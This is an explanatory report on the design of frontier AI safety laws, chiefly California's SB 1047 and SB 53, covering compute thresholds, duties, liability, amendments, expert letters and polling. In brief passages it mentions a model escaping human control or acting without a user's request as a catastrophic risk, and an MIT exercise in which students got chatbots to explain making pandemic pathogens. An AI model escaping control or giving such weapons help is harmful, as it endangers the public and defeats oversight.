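# How frontier AI safety laws are designed, and how expert evidence shapes them

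## What a frontier AI safety law contains and how expert evidence reaches lawmakers

A frontier AI safety law is a statute that places duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators aim these laws at rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no human in charge. Biased hiring software, deepfakes and other common AI harms mostly fall under different statutes, which apply to far more companies.

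Most of these laws date from 2024 or later. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a narrower successor, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a chapter on frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US Congress. The three state laws are so alike that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats them as one regulatory template.

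### Frontier models and training compute

The state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. SB 53 (AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output, and can be adapted to many different tasks. The models behind the well-known chatbots fit that definition.

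The number of operations, which engineers call training compute, is a total over the whole of training, not a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. People who work on these laws confuse the two quantities fairly often. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), in which legislative staff explained the bill to California lawmakers, describes the threshold as operations "per second". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the same mistake.

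For the standard kind of language model, two numbers are enough to estimate the total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the factor of six. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and then working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

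Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 50 trillion training tokens (5 × 10^13):

C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations

That is three times the threshold in the state laws and thirty times the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need about ten weeks to do that much computation.

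N counts only the parameters that are active for a given token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a fraction of the network. If the model above used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its total would fall to 3 × 10^25, and its developer would be outside the state laws but still inside the EU's upper tier. The formula is accurate enough for legal purposes. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, accepts any method accurate to within 30%.

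Deciding which computing to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. California's legislators included fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications made after the original training run. The European Commission also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count all 100. The Commission excludes safety testing and failed experiments. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it. I think that advice is now out of date, as is any rule written before reasoning models.

 

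A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that the link between the main training run and a model's abilities had weakened as developers turned to synthetic data and to models that reason at length before answering.

Heim and Koessler give several practical reasons for basing rules on the number of operations used to train a model, known as training compute, even though the worry is about what the model can do. More compute tends to bring more capability, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms. But they call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because some large models are harmless, some small ones may be harmful, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given ability requires.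 They therefore recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and advise against using it alone to decide which precautions a developer must take.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set 10^26 operations as the threshold at which companies had to notify the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most state bills kept the number. Erben and colleagues suggest that a threshold should cover the ten to twenty most advanced models. CSIS cites estimates for May 2026 from the research institute Epoch AI, according to which the EU's threshold covers about eighteen models and the American one only three. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so the true numbers may well be higher.

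### The usual parts of such a law

The details differ from law to law, but a reader who opens one will generally find most of these parts:

- The scope clause settles who must comply. The state laws put light duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on a large frontier developer, whose annual revenue (with affiliates) exceeds $500 million.
- A definition of catastrophic risk confines the law to extreme cases. In the state laws this means one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or a model's escape from control.
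- The frontier AI framework is the developer's own published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Legislators list the topics; the company chooses the content and must then follow it.
- A transparency report comes out with each new or substantially changed frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments.
- Incident reporting obliges developers to tell an authority about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Deadlines in the state laws run from 24 hours, where lives are in imminent danger, to 15 days.
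- Whistleblower protection forbids a developer to punish or silence employees who report serious dangers.
- An outside audit brings in a reviewer from beyond the company. In a compliance audit the reviewer checks whether the developer followed its own framework. An adequacy assessment is an outside judgment of whether the precautions are good enough, and some bills would give that job to an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a government license.
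- The enforcement clause names who can act and what a violation costs. In all three states only the attorney general can sue over the main duties, for up to $1 million for a first violation, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).
- Preemption decides which level of government prevails, either federal law over state law or state law over the rules of a city or county.

CSIS compared nine frontier AI policies and proposals, including state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks. They differ most visibly on outside audits. Illinois is the first state to require one every year, according to Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

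### How a law can assign responsibility

If an attacker uses a frontier model to write software that shuts down a chain of hospitals, the kind of legal responsibility that legislators chose determines whether the developer has to pay and who receives the money.

The three state laws impose disclosure duties backed by fines. Under them, the attorney general checks whether the developer published its framework, followed it, and reported the incident on time. A developer that did all three owes no fine, however great the damage, and any fine does not compensate the hospitals.

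A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. It focuses on how well the developer behaved rather than what it disclosed. A developer could follow a framework exactly and still breach the duty if the framework's precautions were poor. Legislators can also let a public authority enforce the duty before anyone is hurt.

An injured person can sue for negligence when somebody breaches a duty of care. The hospitals would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the shutdown, and that they suffered a loss. Breach and causation are hard to prove for AI because courts have not settled what a reasonable frontier developer does, and because a criminal's actions came between the model and the harm.

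Under strict liability, the hospitals would still need to show that the model caused their loss, but the developer could not defend itself by showing how careful it had been. A developer that has to pay for all the damage has a reason to find precautions that no regulator has thought of. But careful companies would also have to pay for strangers' acts that they could not have prevented, and they may respond by withholding useful models.

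A safe harbor limits liability for companies that meet stated conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a different bill from SB 315, contains a strong one. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Because negligence is less than recklessness, a negligent developer that met the other conditions would not be liable. Critical harm begins at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so the safe harbor oddly covers the largest disasters but not smaller ones.

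A frontier AI safety law may include a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute itself. Without one, they must wait for a public authority to act or rely on older law. California's SB 53 gives this right to employees if a developer retaliates against them for making a report, but not to victims of an incident. Victims can still sue for negligence, because SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under existing law.

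### From draft to signature, and where evidence enters

Expert evidence can reach lawmakers through a report commissioned before a bill is final. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He then convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Similarly, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre assembled 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to advise on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

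Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the Senate passed it on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The 37-to-0 vote came before the working group finished, so most of the expert material could enter the bill only in the second chamber, the Assembly.

Committees do the detailed work on a bill. They hold hearings, where witnesses testify and answer questions, and they take written testimony and letters from companies, advocacy groups and individuals. Many of these letters propose new wording for the draft. Committee staff then write an analysis that explains the bill, gives its background and lists its supporters and opponents. This analysis may be the only summary of the research that a busy legislator has at hand.

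The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew on mixed material for SB 53. They cited the International AI Safety Report, the work of nearly 100 experts, and an open letter in which several hundred AI experts called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Such a letter shows that informed people are worried, but it doesn't justify any particular legal duty. Polls showing general support for regulation have a similar limit. The staff also described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students, within an hour, got chatbots to name four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Their account doesn't compare this with what the students could have found through a search engine, although the working group had recommended that comparison under the name of marginal risk.

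The influence of evidence and bargaining is hard to separate in amendments, but the committee staff gave reasons for some of the changes in their analysis. They linked the incident reporting system to a recommendation of the working group. They listed other changes, such as removing independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, as responses to the bill's opponents. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 12 September 2025. The Senate agreed to the changes a day later by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

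The governor makes the last decision, to sign or veto the bill. A New York governor can also negotiate "chapter amendments" with legislative leaders, sign the original bill, and have the legislature pass the agreed changes as a separate bill. KPMG found that the final RAISE Act differs substantially from the version the legislature first passed. Evidence and lobbying can therefore change a law after the public hearings end.

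The clearest sign that evidence shaped a law is a reference in the law itself. In SB 53's opening findings, legislators cite both the working group's report and testimony from legislative hearings. These citations are still limited evidence, because the findings impose no duties, name no witness and don't connect the testimony to any particular clause. A match between a recommendation and a provision is good evidence of influence if the recommendation came first and somebody involved confirms the link. A study that appears only in speeches or background pages may have persuaded someone, but the legal text contains no record of it.

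The European Commission used only some of the expert advice on how to count compute. Erben and colleagues suggested allowing a margin of error, and the Commission adopted one. They also advised that the developer of a model assembled from several existing models should count only the largest component, but the Commission told providers to include the compute that trained the combined weights.

Agreement between expert documents also deserves some caution, because the same people often write them. CSIS cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU's code of practice, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the California report and was a vice chair for the same code. They brought experience from one process to the next, but their involvement also means that two documents with the same recommendation may not reflect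 fully independent judgments.

### Testimony to a legislature and expert evidence in court

Expert testimony to a legislature goes through far fewer checks than expert evidence in court. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US federal judge admits expert testimony only if the side calling the expert shows that the witness is qualified, has sufficient facts, and has reliably applied reliable methods to them. Opposing lawyers then cross-examine the witness and may call experts of their own.

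A legislative committee has no comparable test. Its leaders and the bill's author largely choose the witnesses, members may question them closely or not at all, and nobody rules on whether a method is sound. A court must decide what happened in one dispute, while legislators must judge what might happen across a whole industry, often before there are any cases to study. They can properly consider forecasts and informed opinion that a judge might exclude, and they can vote against all of this evidence without giving a reason.

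A negligence suit after a serious AI incident could involve both kinds of evidence. Experts would have to tell the court what a reasonable developer would have done, and the frameworks that companies now publish under these laws would be an obvious starting point.

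## SB 1047: California's vetoed bill on care and liability

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state sue those that did not. Later state laws kept its compute threshold and its requirement to publish safety documents but left out its duty of care.

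Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed a heavily amended version on 28 August, the Senate accepted the changes the next day, and Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

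Sources differ slightly on the counts for the last two votes. Wikipedia's article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, and FastDemocracy also lists 48 Assembly members in favor. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49–15 after the Assembly vote, and 29–9 after the Senate vote in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Members can sometimes add or change a vote after the roll call, which probably explains the differences. Both Assembly counts are below the 54 votes needed to override a veto.

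### Which models the bill covered

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers passed and sent to the governor, set two tests for a "covered model". Training had to use more than 10^26 operations, and the developer had to reasonably estimate that this computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

The bill's compute and cost thresholds nearly coincide if an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour. At half its peak speed, the chip performs about 5 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours and cost about $111 million. At $1 an hour, the same training run would cost $56 million, too little for the bill to cover the model.

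The bill treated a company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model (trained it further on new data) as the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. That much computing costs about $33 million at $2 per chip-hour, so very few companies would have crossed the threshold by accident. Copies of a covered model, alone or combined with other software, counted as "covered model derivatives", and the original developer also had to consider what those might do.

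The final wording left a gap because legislators also attached the $10 million minimum to the definition of a fine-tuned derivative. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, even though cheap fine-tuning is how a criminal would remove a model's safeguards. This looks like a drafting error, since the June version had no such minimum for derivatives. A court could perhaps have closed the gap by finding that the original model had still "materially enabled" the harm.

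From 2027, the state's existing Government Operations Agency would have had to update both operation counts every year by regulation. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

### Critical harm

The developer's duties all concerned "critical harm", the bill's version of what later laws call catastrophic risk. It had four parts:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
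- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

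Legislators never put a number on "mass casualties", whereas the later state laws start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An early version excused any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. Assembly committee staff pointed out that this might excuse a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. A later version limited the exclusion to publicly accessible information, and the August amendments added the reference to an "ordinary person". In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, gives the example of a model that assembles obscure virology papers into a plan for a bioweapon. The harm would count because few people could combine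 the papers, even though each one is public.

### What developers had to do

Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, the precursor to the frontier AI framework. The protocol had to set out precautions that would amount to reasonable care, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. It also had to describe the tests for critical harm, how those tests accounted for later modifications by other people, and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol with limited redactions and show the attorney general the full version on request.

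A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies on other people's computers. The developer would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

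The bill would have required a senior executive to sign a statement of compliance every year and, from January 2026, an outside auditor to examine the company. The auditor would have checked compliance with all the developer's duties, including the duty to take reasonable care, so the audit would have combined a compliance check with an assessment of whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

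The bill also required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Events such as the theft of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) or a model acting without a user's request counted as incidents if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Operators of very large computing clusters, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100 chips, would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

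### Penalties and the duty of care

The bill gave the attorney general the power to enforce its main duties. For a violation that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. The injury did not have to be anywhere near the size of a critical harm. If the computing cost $100 million, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. The later state laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, whatever the model cost.

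The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and court orders. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Legislators called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so even a strong protocol gave no safe harbor. The bill also voided any terms of service that shifted the developer's liability onto its users.

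### How the bill changed in June and August

Some of the opponents' complaints led to changes well before August. The early bill had a "limited duty exemption" for models that would not have hazardous capabilities, but developers had to establish this before training them. The California Chamber of Commerce called that a catch-22, since a company cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet. Committee staff agreed that this was confusing, but they removed the exemption, so the full duties applied to every covered model. Wiener accepted this and the committee's other amendments at the hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

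The Chamber also argued that the shutdown rule would stop companies from publishing their models. The staff partly accommodated this objection by excluding derivative models outside the developer's control from the rule.

Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, made the most detailed request for changes. In a letter of 23 July 2024, the company refused to support the bill as it stood but promised to do so if legislators accepted all its amendments (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted the state to punish developers after a catastrophe and otherwise leave the content of safety protocols to them. It argued that AI safety was too young a science for officials to know which precautions worked. Wiener's amendments of 15 August followed the letter on many points.

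| Point | Before August | Enrolled text | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the protocol's quality | Anthropic asked for the protocol's quality to count |
| New agency | A Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; an existing agency sets thresholds and audit rules with approval from a nine-member board | Anthropic, and others worried about bureaucracy |
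| Criminal exposure | Certificates of compliance under penalty of perjury | Signed statements without the perjury clause | Anthropic |
| Civil penalties before harm | Available | Only where there is an imminent threat to public safety | Anthropic |
| Court orders | Shutdown and deletion of the model named as remedies | Injunctions for any violation; shutdown and deletion no longer named | Anthropic asked for secure storage in place of deletion |
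| Fine-tuning | Operation count only | Operation count plus $10 million | Anthropic and open-source developers |

Changing "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered because it shifted the standard from the result to the developer's conduct. A developer might struggle to assure anyone that a new kind of model was safe, but it could show that it had tested the model as a sensible company would. Calvin explains the change this way, noting that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. He doesn't say who proposed the change. Anthropic is a likely source because it had criticized the old standard, but this is unproven.

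After the changes, the attorney general could no longer seek penalties for a violation that had caused no harm, but could still ask a judge for an injunction to stop it. Calvin thought this power was safe because California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the power was much narrower than before but still open to overreach.

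Legislators also kept other provisions that Anthropic had wanted to change, including the checks on cloud customers, the catch-all category of critical harm and the 72-hour deadline, which the company had wanted to extend to 15 days. In its August letter, Anthropic described the bill as halfway between the version it had proposed and the original. It judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but said it was not certain.

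Other opponents hardly changed their positions. A Meta representative had told the Los Angeles Times (2024) the week before that the bill was "really hard" to fix by editing. In a letter of 19 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Democratic members of Congress acknowledged the added flexibility but still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design.

### The experts' letters

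The best-known expert statements on both sides came out before these amendments. In a commentary for Fortune magazine on 6 August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that the bill would damage American AI. A day later, the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell sent state leaders a letter supporting the bill (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). Bengio (2024) replied to Li on 15 August, the date of Wiener's amendments, in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. These texts are evidence of what the experts thought about a duty of care for large models, but not of what they thought about the final wording.

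Some of the writers also had a connection to the outcome. Wiener's office helped to arrange Bengio's article, according to a note at its end. Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). These connections don't make their arguments wrong, but they do mean that some of the advice Newsom read was not disinterested.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, also opposed the bill, as did Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur. Ng told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not. With researchers of this standing on both sides, legislators could not judge the bill by the prominence of its supporters.

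### Should developers answer for other people's crimes?

Li objected that developers would be held liable for misuse they could not foresee, according to heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the user who intended the harm should be liable.

Anthropic replied that when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't blame the manufacturer, because it has no realistic way to prevent this. An AI developer, however, can train its model to refuse. The company concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Bengio and colleagues added that the bill did not impose strict liability, even after a catastrophe.

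The final text addresses much of Li's objection. Negligence law generally does not blame people for dangers they could not reasonably have foreseen, and a developer would have been responsible only if its model had materially helped the attacker. It was still unclear what would count as reasonable, and the first defendant would have found out at trial. Anthropic, which already had a detailed safety policy, had less to fear from that uncertainty than a rival without one.

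### Open-weight models

The laptop comparison works less well for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain it to comply, and the developer cannot recall the copies they have downloaded.

Much of the public argument concerned the "kill switch" requirement. Li worried about it, and so did the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley. He said in Stanford Law School's interview *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that companies releasing open models could not track changes or make sure that an off switch still worked. But the enrolled text required a shutdown only of copies under the developer's control, as Bengio pointed out in his reply to Li.

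The duty of care was the greater problem for open models. A developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk, and the committee's staff doubted that this was possible. They compared the 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4, according to a leaked description, with the roughly 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning that OpenAI said were enough to start changing a model's behavior, or one part in 65 million. Yet the original developer stayed responsible until somebody else had used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune the model, nearly a third of the minimum for a new covered model. The staff warned that the leaked figures might be unreliable, but even if they were far off, fine-tuning would still take far less data than training.

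Wiener maintained that the bill reduced risk at the source without unduly burdening open development, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). He cited the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the limits on what developers had to control. Bengio was blunter about the burden, writing that compliance would not be a box-checking exercise for much more advanced open models. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, in breach of its terms of use, and that nobody could withdraw from circulation.

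Bengio and Li agreed more than their articles suggest about what the bill could do. If a model were dangerous enough and its safeguards easy enough to remove, reasonable care might mean not publishing the weights. Bengio accepted that result for the most capable models. Li wanted AI policy to encourage open development, as she wrote at the end of her article (reprinted with a translation in Fortune China, 2024). She also wrote there that she was not against AI governance and offered to work with Wiener on a new bill.

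### Start-ups and universities

Li predicted that SB 1047 would harm the "budding AI ecosystem", especially smaller players already at a disadvantage to the technology giants (Fortune, 2024). Supporters answered that the bill applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train. No university laboratory was spending that much on one model, and Bengio and colleagues noted that only the largest start-ups could.

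The threshold protects small developers from direct duties, so critics who said the bill would regulate ordinary start-ups were wrong about the enrolled text. Li made a better argument, quoted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, that the bill would "cripple" academic and public-sector research because universities depend on shared models and data. A university that never trains a covered model would not fall under the law, but it may study one that a company has released. If the company stops releasing its largest models, the university loses access to them. The size of that loss depends on how many open releases the duty of care would have prevented, which neither side estimated.

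Bengio and colleagues also dismissed the threat that companies would leave California. The bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were, so a company that moved to Texas would gain nothing unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

### Regulating models or regulating uses

A group of opponents told Newsom in a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, that no amendment could fix the bill's basic fault, which was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) similarly objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions.

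For many AI harms, this is a good argument. A bank that uses a model to approve loans is easy to find, and the state can regulate its lending whichever model it uses. But the argument works poorly for the harms this bill covers. Someone building a biological weapon won't register as a high-risk user, and murder and sabotage are already crimes. The developer may be the last law-abiding party able to prevent the misuse. Bengio compared AI with pharmaceuticals, aircraft and food, which governments check before anything goes wrong.

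Newsom also overlooked how the bill worked when he complained about basic functions. The bill required developers to prevent critical harm, and it set no safety standard for tasks like drafting emails, even if a covered model was used mostly for them.

### Sacramento or Washington

According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks such as the spread of biological and nuclear weapons because they were matters of national security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Eight members of Congress urged a veto, and Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

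Opponents of SB 1047 asked for a veto on the grounds that AI safety rules should be federal. Bengio and colleagues said they too would prefer federal rules, but that Congress was gridlocked. Anthropic reached the same view and added that California could use guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. Newsom vetoed the bill but didn't give the opponents' federal argument as a reason. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress failed to act, and he rejected the claim that the state had no role in national security risks.

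### Whether anyone had proved the risks

Both sides accepted that the models of 2024 were mostly not capable of causing a critical harm. The Assembly committee's staff considered such a harm from GPT-4 "possible, but unlikely" and described the bill as aimed at models not yet known to exist. Anthropic said current systems were mostly incapable of catastrophic harm, but expected serious misuse to become possible within perhaps one to three years.

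Some investors had called the dangers science fiction. Bengio and colleagues replied that if this were true, companies should not object to being accountable for them. This answer is incomplete, because protocols, audits and legal advice cost money even if no disaster occurs. The professors also wrote that the risks were probable and significant enough to require safety testing, and could emerge within years. They were well placed to judge, but their letter contained no experiment, forecast or estimate of probability that a reader could check. Anthropic referred to its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts but did not include the results.

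Newsom wanted a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. This was a fair demand to make of both camps, but it is in tension with his statement in the same paragraph that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. A trajectory analysis of future models is a forecast, and legislators would have to act on it before anyone could confirm it.

### Was size the wrong measure of danger?

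Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

The committee's staff thought it conceivable that better data and design would one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of a critical harm, so they gave a state agency the power to lower the threshold. But the bill also had a fixed cost test, which excluded any model that cost less than $100 million to train, and this made the agency's power nearly useless. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 9 × 10^25 operations, so the agency could have cut the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 and brought in almost no new models. A specialized biology model that cost $5 million to train would have stayed outside the bill however dangerous it was. As chips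 became cheaper, the cost test would have excluded larger and larger models, and the staff saw that the legislature might have to change the dollar figure.

On the cost test, Newsom had a strong case. His wider claim was weaker, because the bill used size to decide which developers had to investigate their models' risks, not to measure danger. Their further duties depended on the risks they found, which is close to Heim and Koessler's advice to use compute as a first filter. Judging every model by its actual risks, as Newsom seemed to prefer, would require testing every model, including those of the small companies he wanted to protect from regulation. He could have asked for the law to also cover models with dangerous capabilities in a narrow field, but he proposed no test for such capabilities and named no small model that was as dangerous as a large one.

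When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had no replacement ready. He announced that a group of researchers would help design new guardrails, and he chose Li to lead it. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the same operation count as its threshold but dropped the training-cost test and the duty of care. Because of those cuts, a threshold set too high or too low would do less damage.

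## Polls and surveys of AI researchers as evidence

Two kinds of survey are used in the debate over frontier AI laws. Pollsters ask the public whether it wants a law, and research groups ask AI researchers what they expect AI to do, including how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Voters know what they want, so a fair question put to a good sample can measure public opinion within a few points. A perfectly run survey of researchers could still give the wrong answer about whether AI will escape human control, because nobody has comparable authority on that question.

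### The rival polls on SB 1047

Pollsters asked about SB 1047 at least eight times between May and September 2024, and the support they reported ranged from 28% to 78%.

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned a poll in May, according to The American Prospect. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal to require companies to test their most powerful AI systems before release. If a system could help someone shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to "add reasonable safeguards" or be held accountable by the attorney general. The survey presented no arguments against the proposal, and 77% of respondents supported it.

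In August the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a very different poll. According to *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), respondents first read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California. They then read that SB 1047 would set up a new agency, could cost "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars in fines if they ignored "state bureaucrats", and might drive companies out of the state. The question didn't mention safety, and only 28% of respondents supported the bill.

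The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, gave respondents arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). They read that future models might help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also that the bill's supporters were fearmongering and would tie companies up in red tape. After critics complained about earlier polls, AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was skeptical of AI regulation (AIPI, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*).

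Two more pollsters surveyed voters while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) gave voters nationwide almost the same description as the May poll. USC ran its *State poll* (2024) with two California state universities. It is the only poll in the table by people who had no part in the dispute over the bill, but USC announced the result a day after the veto.

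| Dates in 2024 | Who was behind it | Sample | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | A sponsor of the bill | 800 likely California voters | The case for testing and safeguards | 77% | Not given |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| 9–12 August | Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | The case against the bill | 28% | 46% |
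| 11–13 September | A sponsor of the bill | 1,136 registered US voters | The case for testing and safeguards | 78% | 12% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI and Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |
| 12–25 September | Three universities | 1,685 likely California voters | Question not printed in the news release | 57% | 15% |

AIPI also found 65% support in early August and 70% later that month, according to The American Prospect.

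### How much the wording mattered

The 49-point gap between the May and August polls is too large to be due to chance, since the largest margin of error in the table is 5.2 points. The polls also differed in other ways, including the kind of people sampled and the version of the bill, and no pollster isolated the effect of wording by giving different wordings to random halves of one sample. Still, wording seems to be the best explanation, because support was highest where respondents read only the case for the bill and lowest where they read only the case against it.

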